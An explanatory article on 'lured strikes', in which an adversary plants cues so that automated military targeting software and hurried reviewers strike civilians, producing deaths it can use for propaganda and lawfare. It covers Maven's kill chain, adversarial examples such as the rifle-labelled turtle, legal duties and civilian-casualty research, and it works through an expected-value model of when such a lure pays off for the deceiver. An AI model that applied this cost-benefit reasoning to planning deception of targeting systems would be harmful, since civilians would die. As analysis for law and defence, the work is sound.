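# Luring automated targeting into striking civilians for propaganda or legal advantage

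## What a lured strike is and where software enters targeting

A lured strike is an attack on civilians that the attacker's enemy deliberately causes by supplying cues that suggest a military target. The enemy wants the attack to happen because the deaths can discredit the attacker and support a charge that it broke the law. Such a deception could work against a human observer alone, but legal scholars have taken an interest in it because the software used in automated targeting can make mistakes that no human observer would make. Automated targeting is the use of software to find, classify, rank or engage targets, with or without human approval of each strike.

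Suppose two armies are fighting over a town where several families have taken shelter in a warehouse. The army holding the town knows the families are there and makes the warehouse look like a supply depot. The other army's software detects the building in a drone feed, labels it and adds it to a list of proposed targets. An officer who has a few minutes to review the entry finds nothing wrong and approves the strike. Within hours, the army holding the town releases footage of the dead.

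The depot-like appearance is a planted cue, a signal, object or behaviour arranged to make others mistake a civilian site or person for a military target. The officer follows procedure and the footage is genuine, which is much of why the tactic would be hard to answer. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik uses the term "civilian false positive" for a deception meant to make an enemy's AI system treat civilians as targets.

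### The steps of a strike

Armed forces divide a strike into steps, but not all in the same way. The US Air Force uses six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Tracing a planted cue through the process is easier with seven: detection, classification, nomination, review, approval, attack and damage assessment. Much of what the public knows about software at these steps concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship targeting platform, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

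At the detection step, software scans images and other data and flags what seems out of the ordinary, and people then review what it has flagged. There is too much data for people to review it all. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, and US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars produced with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike that uses technology now in service. In it, the algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

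Classification labels what has been flagged. On a Maven screen, a yellow box appears around a possible target in live video, and an analyst is responsible for validating the label. Software can also classify people. In the Airwars story, a program uses phone records, social media contacts and facial recognition cameras to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. A man named Christo scores seven, the cut-off for membership, and an operator has to confirm or reject the rating. Nobody in the story plants false signs, but ordinary life produces enough of them that it would be hard to prove afterwards that somebody had arranged one.

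Nomination puts the labelled object forward as a proposed target. In a demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow and offering a commander options. A user selects the detection to pursue, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also search for patterns across thousands of detections. In a book on Maven quoted by CSIS, one US official said these models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

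In human review, a person checks a proposed target before anyone approves the strike. One Palantir tool helps by searching within a chosen distance of the target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians gather. The search always covers the No Strike List, a register of certain civilian facilities around the world, and commanders decide which other data to add. The list can be out of date, so Palantir's engineers think phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers could help. The targeting officer can confirm or reject these additions.

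The check's value depends on how much time and independent information the reviewer has. Airwars' analyst has three minutes, cannot read the dialect of an intercepted message and has no translator on duty, so the analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it, makes this more likely. A reviewer who looks only at the drone feed that misled the software has not made an independent check.

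Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, told the media in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. But the pace has changed. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalled that a four-star general had to approve every bomb at the time, and that in 2015 planners of strikes in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours comes to one every 86 seconds. That average is a poor measure of the care taken over each target, because officers work in parallel and may have vetted many targets before the war. Still, it suggests why witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military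 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Once somebody has approved a target, the attack can be largely automatic. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, by Rozouvan, draws on conversations with Palantir in May 2026 and describes a case in which the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot only had to release the missile. A pilot with time to look can still stop a bad strike. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was flying over an Afghan town in 2010 while a US convoy below took fire from buildings. The rules allowed bombing, but Cantwell and another pilot held off for fear of killing townspeople. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

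Damage assessment is the last step. It is one of Maven's components (Defense One, 2026), and users can watch a strike's effects through surveillance feeds and judge whether it did what they wanted. The feeds can show that a roof has fallen in, but people on the ground usually learn first who was under it. In a lured strike, those people include the deceiver, who knew before the strike.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

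The steps above describe a decision-support system, which is software that suggests targets or supplies information about them to people who decide whether to strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw inferences from data to classify people or objects, as examples of decision-support systems, and Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet as examples of autonomous weapons.

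These categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Where software links the sensor to the missile, a single human confirmation may be all that separates the two categories. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is working to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

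*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik's post for West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a fictional lured strike. Villagers are walking home from market with toy turtles when an occupying army's automated sentry guns mistake the toys for rifles and kill dozens of people. The occupier withdraws the guns amid the outrage, and learns weeks later that its enemy had made the toys and smuggled them into the town. The toys have a real precedent. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when they rotated and flipped it.

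A human guard would have seen a turtle. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to fire after seeing the software's label, so the deception must also fool that person, unless they approve the label without really checking it. Kwik notes that this kind of deception only influences the operator, who makes the decision. This complicates any account of who caused the deaths.

### How a lured strike differs from related acts

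A lured strike differs from similar acts in who wanted the strike and who knew that civilians were there. The comparison below covers clear cases.

| Act | What happens | Who wanted the strike? | Who knew civilians were there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lured strike | A deceiver makes civilians look like a military target | The deceiver wanted civilians hit; the attacker wanted a military target hit | The deceiver |
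| Human shield | One side uses civilians' presence to protect a military target | The attacker, if anyone | The shielding side, and usually the attacker |
| Provocation | One side uses violence to draw a harsh response that harms civilians and costs the responder support | Both sides | Usually both sides |
| Staged incident | One side arranges an attack or scene and presents it as the other's act | The side that staged it | The side that staged it |
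| Lawful ruse | A deceiver draws fire onto a decoy, away from civilians | Both sides | Nobody, as there were none |
| Honest mistake | The attacker misreads a civilian site or person without any deception | The attacker, who believed the target was military | Nobody involved in the decision |

A human shield is easy to confuse with a lure, since both put civilians in danger for military gain. Vestner (2019), in *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, describes shielding as placing civilians next to military targets, or military targets next to civilians, to prevent attacks. The attacker must know about the civilians for a shield to deter an attack, but a lure fails if the attacker recognises them as civilians. Vestner also observes that if the attack happens anyway, others can blame the attacker more effectively when more civilians die. A side that uses shields may therefore benefit from a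 strike it hoped to prevent, so the benefit does not prove that it wanted the strike.

Kwik explains that the law generally permits ruses, such as false signals and other tricks, so long as they break no other rule of war. A dummy tank in an empty field is the easy case. What Kwik calls the agnostic false positive falls between the dummy tank and the lured strike. In that case, the deceiver only wants the enemy to waste its fire and does not care whether it hits a bus or a tree. A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in a war with China, jamming and spoofing could cause some weapons aimed at military targets to strike civilians instead. The wreckage would look much the same in all of these cases. Only evidence of what the deceiver intended could distinguish them, and the deceiver holds most of that evidence.

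A 2019 US strike in Syria looks like an honest mistake. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises findings by The Intercept and Airwars. During the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the labourer lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone planted a cue.

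### Legal duties and lawfare

The law of war places three basic duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking whatever steps are feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.

A planted cue first causes an error in verification, which then carries over into the proportionality assessment. An officer who believes a warehouse holds only supplies will put the expected civilian deaths at or near zero, so almost any strike will look proportionate. This is one reason it matters where in the process verification happens. Wolf argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify applies at every stage where such software is used, including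 deciding what counts as a lawful target, classifying a particular person or object, and identifying and locating the target. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that shortens the time for checking by choosing to use AI cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, the enemy's violations do not release the attacker from its duties towards civilians either. But the duty is to do what is feasible, and a careful attacker might do all of that and still be fooled. Lawyers have not settled who is responsible for the deaths when a deceiver has interfered with a weapon without taking full control of it.

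Lawfare is the use of law, legal proceedings or accusations of illegality to achieve a military or political goal. An accusation made after a lured strike would be partly true, because the attacker did kill civilians and may have been careless in checking the target. The accuser would leave out its own role in luring the strike.

### No confirmed case against an AI system

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an adversary deceived an AI targeting system into striking civilians. Legal writing on the deception of military AI still relies on invented examples. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) opens with an imagined convoy on a contested highway. Recent reporting on real strikes has focused on system performance rather than enemy deception. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi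 (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. In Kwik's story, the occupying army needs weeks of investigation to discover the trick, even with full access to its own guns. Outsiders rarely see targeting data, and a real deceiver would have strong reason to keep quiet, so a lured strike could be publicly recorded as an honest mistake. An army that has killed civilians through its own carelessness also has an obvious motive to claim that the enemy lured it, so a careless strike could be wrongly recorded as a lured one.

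## What an adversary stands to gain, and what the evidence says

A side that lures its enemy into killing civilians expects the deaths to hurt the enemy more than they hurt its own cause. Whether it is right depends partly on how people respond when an army kills civilians. Political scientists have studied this closely in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they looked at ordinary wartime deaths rather than lured strikes, so applying their findings here takes some inference.

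### The possible gains

The most obvious gain is outrage abroad, which is more useful against an attacker that relies on foreign support. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), point out that Israel depends on close ties with Europe and the United States, and argue that Western support would plummet if Israel adopted a strategy of mass casualties. A single mistaken strike is far less serious than such a strategy, but several in a row could strain the same ties.

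Civilian deaths may also win the adversary recruits or sympathisers at home. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), quote a 24-year-old Iraqi who told the *New York Times* in 2004 that Americans returning fire hit only civilians and that "this is why we love the mujahedeen."

An adversary may also gain if a lured strike leads its opponent to tighten its own rules on when it may strike. *Gender and Human Shielding* (Kinsella, 2017) cites an Afghan general, Mohaidin Ghori, who said in 2010 that Taliban mines and the fear of killing civilians restricted his troops' movement. Ghori said that Taliban fighters were firing from behind women and children on rooftops, so his troops had to hold their fire or advance more slowly. He was describing human shielding, but a lured strike could have a similar effect on later strikes. Commanders who have just killed a group of families may hesitate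 to strike the next warehouse, even if it holds weapons.

Legal proceedings can be useful to the accuser even if they fail. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, describes in a case study of Hamas and human shields how Hamas can respond to civilian deaths by accusing Israel of war crimes, which could lead to sanctions. The centre also counts tying up an opponent's time and winning a public relations victory as lawfare.

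The deceived army might even withdraw a weapon that otherwise works, as the occupying army does in Kwik's story of the toy turtles. The adversary could gain more from an error in automated targeting than from a human one. An army can retrain or remove one officer who misread a drone feed, but a software flaw may be present everywhere the army uses that software.

A lure could also make the other side look like the aggressor before a war has fully begun. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys considers an adversary that feeds an autonomous weapon false information so that the weapon fires first. A militant group that launches rockets from a school may strengthen its opponent's claim of self-defence, but that claim is much harder to make if the opponent's weapon strikes the school before anybody has fired from it.

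### The costs, and a simple model

The strike kills the deceiver's own people, or at least people it claims to protect. The trick may also fail, because the software might ignore the cue or a reviewer might reject the target. If the deception becomes public, the deceiver has to explain why it arranged civilian deaths and blamed someone else.

A simple formula puts the gains and costs together:

expected value = p[(1 − q)G − qL] − c

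Here p is the chance that the enemy strikes, and q is the chance that somebody exposes the lure after a strike. G is the deceiver's gain if the lure stays hidden, L is the loss if it is exposed, and c is what the deceiver gives up to make the attempt, whether or not the strike happens.

This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units: p = 0.3, G = 10, L = 15 and c = 1. With a 10% chance of exposure (q = 0.1), the part in square brackets is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, and the expected value is 0.3 × 7.5 − 1 = 1.25. With a 40% chance of exposure, the gain and loss cancel out (6 − 6 = 0), so the expected value is −c, or −1. The deceiver breaks even when q is about 0.27.

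Changing p as well gives the following values.

| Chance of a strike (p) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.63 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.13 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.25 | −1 |

The deceiver cannot expect to gain from a lure once q reaches G/(G + L), which is 0.4 here, however easy the targeting system is to fool. An army that cannot recognise every false target could therefore still make the tactic unattractive by reliably exposing it afterwards. Stopping most of the strikes also works, because at p = 0.1 the deceiver would need complete secrecy just to break even.

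The formula has no separate term for the people who die in the strike. Counting their deaths as a loss of 3 whenever a strike happens would cut the value at q = 0.1 from 1.25 to 0.35, though a faction that cares little about those families might count the deaths as nothing. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the enemy spots a lure, holds its fire and publishes what it found, which would make the tactic less attractive.

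On the other hand, the break-even calculation assumes that exposure cancels the whole gain, which is probably too strict. In Kwik's scenario, the sentry guns are gone before the deception is exposed. If the deceiver keeps 6 of the 10 units of gain after exposure, the break-even chance of exposure rises from 0.27 to 0.35.

Nobody has published measurements of these quantities for a real lure. Research on other civilian deaths gives some idea of G and L, but little information about p or q.

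### Provocation theory

The closest thing to an established theory of the tactic concerns provocation. Kydd and Walter start from a group that is far more hostile to its government than most citizens are. To win over moderates, the group attacks in the hope that the government will respond with force that harms civilians in the group's home territory. Their example is ETA, the Basque separatist organisation. For years the Spanish government answered ETA's attacks with repressive measures against the Basque community, and this turned many Basques against Madrid even if they did not condone the attacks. (The Kosovo Liberation Army's attacks on Serbian forces in the late 1990s are another much-discussed example.)

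The harsh response works as propaganda because people learn about the government from it. According to Kydd and Walter, David Lake argued in *Rational Extremism* (2002) that moderates use a government's attacks to judge what kind of leaders they face and whether those leaders would ever negotiate with them. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson formalized this kind of reasoning in *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007). In their model, an extremist faction competes with a more moderate one for the same population's support and must decide whether to attack the government in the hope of provoking a response.

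In this model, counterterror operations can radicalise people by damaging the economy or by changing what the population believes about the government's motives. Kydd and Walter explain that beliefs change because a government that could have responded precisely, but chose not to, reveals that it does not care about its citizens' welfare. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson show that provocation can succeed but can also fail.

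A calculation much simpler than their model shows how beliefs might change. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the army is indifferent to civilian lives. An indifferent army would have a 50% chance of hitting a family home in a given month, and a careful army would have a 10% chance. After such a strike, the resident should raise the 30% to about 68%, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07) ≈ 0.68.

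Suppose an adversary lured the army into the strike, and the lure would have fooled a careful army as easily as an indifferent one. A resident who knew this would learn nothing about the army's motives from the strike and should go back to 30%. Exposing the lure would therefore undo this part of the adversary's gain, even if the resident felt no anger at the deception. It would not repair a destroyed market or power station, so any support that came from economic damage might last longer.

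Luring and provocation also suit different kinds of opponent. Kydd and Walter think provocation requires a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the population whose support the provoking group wants, while one firmly committed to human rights would refuse to retaliate indiscriminately. A lure can work without brutality, because an army that would never knowingly bomb a shelter full of families might still bomb one it mistook for a supply depot. An army known for restraint would also have more to lose from such a strike.

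They advise governments to respond as precisely as possible, which takes good intelligence. This is harder against a lure, because the deceiver has interfered with the intelligence. Collecting more intelligence helps only if some of it comes from a source the planted cue has not affected.

### Do civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

Condra and Shapiro tested whether civilian deaths changed the level of violence in Iraq. They compared 168,730 insurgent attacks recorded by the US-led Coalition with civilian deaths recorded by Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation. The data covered each of Iraq's 104 districts, week by week, from February 2004 to February 2009.

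Violent places tend to have both more attacks and more civilian deaths, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. Condra and Shapiro argued that, after accounting for a district's recent violence, whether a stray round hits a civilian is largely luck. So they looked at changes from one week to the next, and also compared districts with similar patterns of violence over the previous weeks.

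In the comparison of similar districts, each civilian killed by the Coalition was followed by about 0.16 extra insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the next week. The median Coalition incident in the data killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 residents, which works out to roughly 0.9 extra attacks per incident. The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The main regression in the same paper gives about 0.003 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death, around a sixtieth of the other estimate. Condra and Shapiro note that the two methods use different samples and do not match exactly. Both show an increase in attacks, and the result held when they checked whether the Coalition was killing more civilians in places where it expected trouble.

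They think this was mainly because residents stopped passing on information, rather than because more people took up arms. Attacks with rifles and roadside bombs, which neighbours are best placed to notice and report, increased after Coalition killings. Rocket and mortar attacks, which fighters can launch from far away, did not. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, later found more direct evidence in newly declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces harmed civilians. A deceiver could therefore benefit from a lured strike without gaining any recruits, if neighbours became less willing to report what they saw.

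But this benefit is short-lived. An exposure a month later might come too late to prevent the extra attacks, though it could still affect a court case or a decision about a weapon.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that violence in Afghanistan rose slowly, not immediately, after civilian deaths. It found no similar slow reaction in Iraq. RFE/RL reported that Shapiro told an event in Washington that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. The researchers suggested that protecting civilians could reduce insurgent recruitment.

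They also found no evidence that errant air strikes in other areas led to more violence, and concluded that propaganda was not driving the effect. This suggests that an adversary would struggle to provoke violence across a whole country with footage of one strike, since apparently only people near the dead responded with attacks. The finding covers only violence inside Afghanistan, so it doesn't show how the same footage might affect opinion in Washington or Brussels.

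### Whom do civilians blame?

How much a group would lose by being exposed depends on whether people would turn against it for arranging the deaths of its own civilians. The Iraqi data offer some evidence on this, since civilian deaths caused by insurgents were followed by fewer insurgent attacks. Condra and Shapiro attribute the drop to residents giving the Coalition more information. The effect was weaker in the comparison of similar districts, and there was no reliable sign of it in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. Some insurgents evidently worried about losing support. In a 2009 rulebook that Condra and Shapiro cite, the Taliban told fighters to do their utmost to avoid civilian deaths in suicide attacks.

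In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) measured attitudes toward the Taliban and foreign forces in Afghanistan. Asking Afghans outright whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous and unreliable, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. Interviewers asked about proposals that both the Taliban and foreign forces had publicly supported, such as prison reform. They told a randomly chosen third of respondents that the Taliban backed the proposal, told another third that foreign forces did, and named no backer to the rest. If people liked a proposal more when told the Taliban backed it, that indicated support for the Taliban.

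*Support for Combattants* (2011), an earlier version of the study, describes a survey of 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces in January and February 2011. Before the questions about policy, interviewers asked whether either side had harmed the respondent or his family in the past year. Men who reported harm by the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force, were less supportive of ISAF and more supportive of the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban slightly reduced support for the Taliban and had no clear effect on support for ISAF.

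The difference between those two transfers of support was 0.42 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81, so it could be anything from trivial to large. *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2014) concludes that the Taliban had far more latitude to harm civilians than ISAF did, though not complete freedom. It also cites UN data showing that the Taliban had caused at least 80% of civilian casualties since 2008.

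ISAF could recover much of the support it had lost. Because compensation was a sensitive subject, interviewers asked instead whether the force responsible had "approached" the family afterwards. ISAF's payments were typically around $2,500. Among men ISAF had harmed, those it later approached were 0.91 standard deviations less favourable to the Taliban than the rest, which nearly cancelled out the effect of the harm. Prompt compensation might reduce G in the formula even if nobody ever found out about the lure.

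This evidence has limits. The researchers randomised the endorsements but not the harm, and ISAF did not choose at random whom to compensate. The researchers also interviewed no women. A lured strike does not fit neatly into either of their categories, because one side drops the bomb and the other arranges for it to fall on civilians. The data barely support a guess, but the most likely reading is that people who already favour the deceiver would go on blaming the army that fired.

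People with weaker loyalties might react differently. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, argue that publicising the harm insurgents do to the people they claim to represent can reduce support for the insurgents. In related work, they found that simply telling people their country had suffered more violence than its neighbours could have the same effect.

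An attacker that tries to publicise a lure also has a credibility problem. Kinsella describes how armies shift the blame for dead human shields onto the shields themselves or the forces they protect. Audiences have heard this kind of explanation many times, including from the US military after a deadly strike in Mosul in 2017, and may dismiss it even when it is true. Exposure matters to the deceiver only if people believe it, so q in the formula could be much lower than the chance that an investigator finds the planted cue.

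### How audiences abroad react

Foreign audiences and the attacker's own public seem to care a great deal about intent. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on how people react to civilian deaths. Support for using force fell as the description of the deaths changed from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. People reacted less strongly when the strike was militarily effective, but they still cared about the civilians.

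That is a problem for a deceiver, because a lured strike is an accident for the attacker. To get the full benefit, the deceiver has to persuade people that the attacker meant to kill civilians or should have foreseen their deaths. Automated targeting could make the second accusation easier. If officers approved a machine's suggestion after a brief look, as critics have alleged in Gaza, the resulting deaths may seem foreseeable even though nobody intended them. Roblin's experiments, as Inkstick describes them, did not test this.

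Some audiences also accept more civilian deaths than one might expect. In a 2015 experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about 20 Taliban leaders meeting in a building with 40 civilians inside. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror*, 66% approved of killing everyone in an air strike rather than letting the leaders escape. A lured strike has no such military gain, so approval would presumably be lower. Still, the result suggests that a deceiver cannot count on outrage among the attacker's own voters, especially when the dead are foreigners.

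### Would an accident or a fake do just as well?

The main objection is that luring may be unnecessary. Armies already kill civilians by mistake, and an adversary can publicise those deaths without risking exposure, because it did not arrange them. It can also fabricate images of a strike that never happened.

Accidents reduce the value of a lure because the adversary would get some of the propaganda anyway. If the attacker is already killing civilians by accident every week, one more incident might add only 4 units of value rather than 10. With the other numbers unchanged and a 10% chance of exposure, the expected value falls from 1.25 to −0.37, and the adversary would do better to wait for the next accident.

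The strongest reason to lure a strike rather than wait for an accident is that the adversary can choose the timing, which can matter a lot in politics. Kydd and Walter observe that Hamas's attacks in the 1990s coincided with the ratification and implementation of peace accords, when a loss of trust could do the most damage. An adversary could, for example, lure a strike just before a vote on arms sales. But a strike at such a convenient time is also more likely to make investigators suspicious.

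Fabrication takes few resources and can work quickly. NATO StratCom COE observes that first impressions frame the story of a strike, and that images of suffering civilians influence the public more than careful legal arguments do. If a deceiver only wants a few days of outrage, a convincing fake may be enough.

The same formula can compare a fake with a lure. Suppose a fake costs 0.2 to make, needs no strike (so p = 1), and brings a gain of 5 if people believe it and a loss of 5 if they find out. With a 30% chance of exposure it is worth 1.8, more than the lure's 1.25. With a 40% chance it is worth only 0.8. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that fabrication is the better choice unless people are considerably more likely to see through a fake than to discover a lure.

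A real strike may well be more useful to an adversary than a fabricated one if anybody investigates seriously. A real strike leaves bodies, damaged buildings and weapon fragments, and the attacking army's own records will confirm that it fired. If the strike is fabricated, the accused army may be able to show that none of its aircraft or weapons were nearby. This matters most for the slower gains, because an army is unlikely to withdraw a targeting system over an attack that its own logs show never happened, and a court will want more evidence than a video.

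But an investigation that confirms a real strike may also uncover the lure, and this would damage the adversary more than being caught faking a strike, because real people died. The adversary could instead wait for a genuine accident and exaggerate it. That would still give investigators something real to confirm, without the effort and most of the risk of setting a lure.

Luring therefore makes most sense against an army that seldom kills civilians by mistake and whose allies take investigations seriously. Such an army offers few real accidents to exploit, and investigations would soon expose fabricated ones. But it is also likely to keep good records of its strikes, so it has a better chance than most of discovering the deception.

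## Kosovo, 1998–1999: provoked reprisals and a television station left staffed

In the Kosovo war, Albanian rebels attacked Serbian police knowing that the police would take revenge on Albanian villagers. About a year later, Serbian state television kept people at work overnight in a building NATO had threatened to bomb, and 16 of them died when NATO bombed it. Both cases show how one side can benefit from the deaths of its own people, and some of those involved later spoke frankly about it. Neither was a lured strike, because nobody deceived a sensor or a targeting officer. Serbian forces knew they were attacking villages, and NATO hit the building it meant to hit.

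### Rebellion and reprisal

Kosovo, where 80–90% of the people were Albanian, was a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. In 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević revoked its autonomy, and the authorities removed Albanians from most government jobs. For about eight years most Albanians followed Ibrahim Rugova's campaign of passive resistance. They boycotted elections, withheld taxes and set up their own schools and health services. Rugova argued in 1992 that "it is better to do nothing and stay alive than be massacred."

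The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a small insurgent force, rejected this approach and rose to prominence in late 1997 by repeatedly shooting Serbian police. In late February 1998, Serbian forces attacked a village and a compound they suspected of harbouring rebels, killing about 75 Albanians, including civilians. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016) puts the death toll at nearly 2,000 for the year of fighting before NATO intervened. A writer for the London Review of Books visited a village where the KLA had killed two policemen in an ambush two days earlier. The police had then severely beaten any Albanians they could catch.

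Western governments condemned Belgrade, imposed sanctions and threatened air strikes. Milošević agreed to a ceasefire in October 1998, but the KLA used it to retake territory and renew its attacks, and Serbian forces resumed their campaign. After peace talks failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Within weeks Serbian forces had expelled about 850,000 Albanians, half the province's Albanian population, and killed about 10,000. Milošević gave in after 11 weeks of bombing and withdrew his forces from Kosovo.

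### What KLA leaders said about the reprisals

Alan Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) draws on interviews that many of the participants gave in 2000. Hashim Thaçi, a founder of the KLA and its political chief, said, "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives." Jakup Krasniqi, the deputy commander of its general staff, said that the danger of retaliation against civilians was well known. A KLA fighter told the BBC that Serbian forces were guaranteed to take revenge on civilians whenever the KLA acted.

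These statements show that the KLA expected reprisals, but not that it wanted them. Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA commander and co-founder, came closer to saying that it did. He said the KLA knew its attacks would have no military value and intended them to "make the enemy show its real face". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator at the peace talks, said every Albanian, including, of course, the KLA, realised that more civilian deaths made intervention more likely.

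Interviews from 2000 call for some caution, because people who have won a war may describe a confused series of decisions as a plan. A press account from May 1998 is harder to dismiss, because it appeared before anyone knew whether the strategy would work. It cited Bardhyl Mahmuti, a pro-KLA politician, in reporting that the rebels hoped to draw heavy Yugoslav barrages and win international sympathy, as the Croats had done at Vukovar.

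Thaçi gave a different emphasis in an interview for PBS's *War in Europe*, explaining the rebellion as a response to worsening violence by Milošević's regime. The two accounts are compatible, because people can rebel because of repression and still choose their tactics for the effect on foreign governments.

NATO knew what the KLA was doing. Kuperman quotes confidential minutes of NATO's governing council that call the KLA "the main initiator of the violence" and describe an apparent "deliberate campaign of provocation". In 1998 NATO had said it did not want to become the KLA's air force. It intervened anyway, so exposing a provocation does not necessarily stop it from working. By early 1999 the governments concerned also had to consider what would happen to Albanian civilians if NATO stayed out.

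### Did the hope of intervention cause the war?

Kuperman's explanation relies on moral hazard, an idea from the study of insurance. People who have insured a car against theft may park it somewhere less safe, and those who have insured it for more than it is worth may even arrange the theft. Kuperman argues that the prospect of humanitarian intervention can similarly encourage a vulnerable group to take up arms recklessly, or to provoke attacks on its own civilians so that outsiders will come to its aid.

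He tests this against other explanations for a rebellion that looked suicidal. Rugova said that Serbian officials had warned him in late 1997 of a plan to destroy Albanian villages, which suggests that the Albanians did not simply fail to foresee massive retaliation. They also had something to lose, because years of passive resistance had largely kept them safe from mass killing. And they did not expect to defeat Serbia alone. Until 1997, Albanian militants had at most a few hundred weapons, while Belgrade could call on about 34,000 police and armed reserves in the province.

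In 1993, almost five years before the rebellion began in earnest, a press report described a plan that relied on the hope of outside help. Albanian fighters would retreat to the mountains when war broke out and hold on until Western forces attacked. Western signals later encouraged the fighters. One said the decisive moment came in June 1998, when a photographer photographed the US diplomat Richard Holbrooke meeting a rebel. Gorani recalled a foreign diplomat saying that Kosovo would get no permanent diplomatic presence from abroad until it passed a "quota" of 5,000 deaths.

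Kuperman also argues that if the United States had not threatened air strikes in autumn 1998, Belgrade might have ended the rebellion with a few hundred deaths, mostly of rebels and their supporters. This is difficult to reconcile with his view that Serbian forces held back in early 1998, apparently because they feared triggering an intervention. Without that fear, they might have killed far more people.

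Bílková (2012), in *Some Caution, Please*, summarises Jon Western's reply that the Kosovo case is problematic on the question of "who provoked whom", and that it is one-sided to hold the KLA responsible for the whole escalation. Events before the KLA emerged support this view. According to openDemocracy's *Limits of Prudence*, at least 32 protesters died in January 1990, and Serbian violence in 1990–1992 convinced Kosovo Albanians that Milošević himself wanted to provoke a war.

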